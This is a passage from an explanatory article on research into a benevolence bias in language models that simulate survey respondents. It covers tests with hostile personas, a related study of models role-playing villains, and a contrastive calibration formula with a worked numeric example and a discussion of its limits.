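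They also borrowed a technique from human surveys, asking for sincere answers and promising that nobody would judge them. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's average gap from about 0.20 to 0.26, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. An instruction to value logic and evidence raised it to about 0.24. Reassurance helps people who are afraid of being judged, but there is no reason to expect it to help a model whose lean comes from training.

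Chapala and colleagues also point out that on every question where they could identify an approved answer, it was the more left-leaning one. A model's apparent kindness may therefore be partly a political lean. The two are hard to tell apart from, for example, a model's answer to a survey question about government spending on health insurance.

### The limit with hostile personas

For the hardest test, Li and colleagues had the models play unpleasant people by rewriting every respondent's profile to make the person antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. Answers from such people should be much less benevolent than those of the general public. The hostile profiles made the models' answers less benevolent on expecting fairness, interpreting kindly and softening emotions. But they never made the answers less benevolent than those of ordinary respondents on social approval, helping others and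 avoiding harm, and sometimes made them slightly more benevolent.

The researchers conclude that the models have lost some of their ability to imitate less benevolent people. The evidence is good for social approval and harm, but weaker for helping others. In the main results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash already scored slightly below the human level on that trait with ordinary profiles, so it can give less benevolent answers in some conditions. The researchers also did not run hostile profiles on models from before post-training, which would have shown whether the models ever had this ability.

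*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested models on playing fictional characters ranging from moral paragons to villains, and found that they did worse as the characters became less moral. The models had most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often made them crudely aggressive instead. A simulated survey could go wrong in the same way if a model replaced ordinary selfishness with a caricature.

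### Contrastive calibration

Since none of the prompts removed the bias, Li and colleagues corrected the answer probabilities instead. Their method, contrastive calibration, asks the model each question twice. The first prompt describes the respondent, and the second says only "You are a survey respondent." The method then combines the two sets of probabilities:

P*(a) ∝ P(a | persona, question) / P(a | neutral, question)^α

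Here a is an answer, and α sets the strength of the correction. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The neutral probabilities show what the model tends to answer when it knows nothing about the person, and dividing by them removes part of that tendency.

Suppose a question has a kinder and a harsher answer. The model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 when playing a particular person, and 0.8 and 0.2 with the neutral prompt. If α is 0.5, the method divides by square roots:

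Kinder answer: 0.7 / √0.8 ≈ 0.783

Harsher answer: 0.3 / √0.2 ≈ 0.671

Dividing each result by their sum, 1.454, gives about 0.54 and 0.46. In log-odds, the method subtracts half of the neutral prompt's 1.39 from the persona's 0.85, leaving 0.15.

With α at 0, the answers don't change. With α at 1, the same example gives 0.37 and 0.63, so the harsher answer becomes the more likely one. In experiments on Qwen3-32B, an α of about 0.5 brought all six traits close to the human level, while an α of 1 pushed several below it. An α of 0.5 also brought GPT-4.1-mini's average close to the human level on each of the four question sources.

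The correction can overshoot because the neutral answer reflects knowledge as well as bias. If most people choose the kinder answer, a good model should lean that way before it learns anything about the respondent. Suppose 70% of people like the one in the example choose the kinder answer. The model's original 0.7 was then correct, and calibration at 0.5 introduces an error of 16 points. The formula gives the same result whether the true figure is 70% or 54%.

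Choosing the right value of α requires human answers. Li and colleagues tested different values against human answers to the same questions they were correcting, so their results don't show how well α = 0.5 would work on a new subject. An average bias near zero may also result from errors in opposite directions that cancel out. In the tests by Chapala and colleagues, the larger Llama model had the smallest average bias of the three models partly because it gave the approved answer too often on some questions and too rarely on others.

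Calibration works without access to the weights, but it needs the model's probability for each answer option, which some companies don't provide. A researcher could estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this would be expensive. The estimates would also be unreliable for rare answers, because the formula would divide by a very small and uncertain number.

Calibration also leaves the bias in the weights, so each new question needs the extra neutral query. A developer could in principle make the correction permanent by distilling the calibrated probabilities into a student model, though the student would learn the overshoot too. Li and colleagues did not try this.
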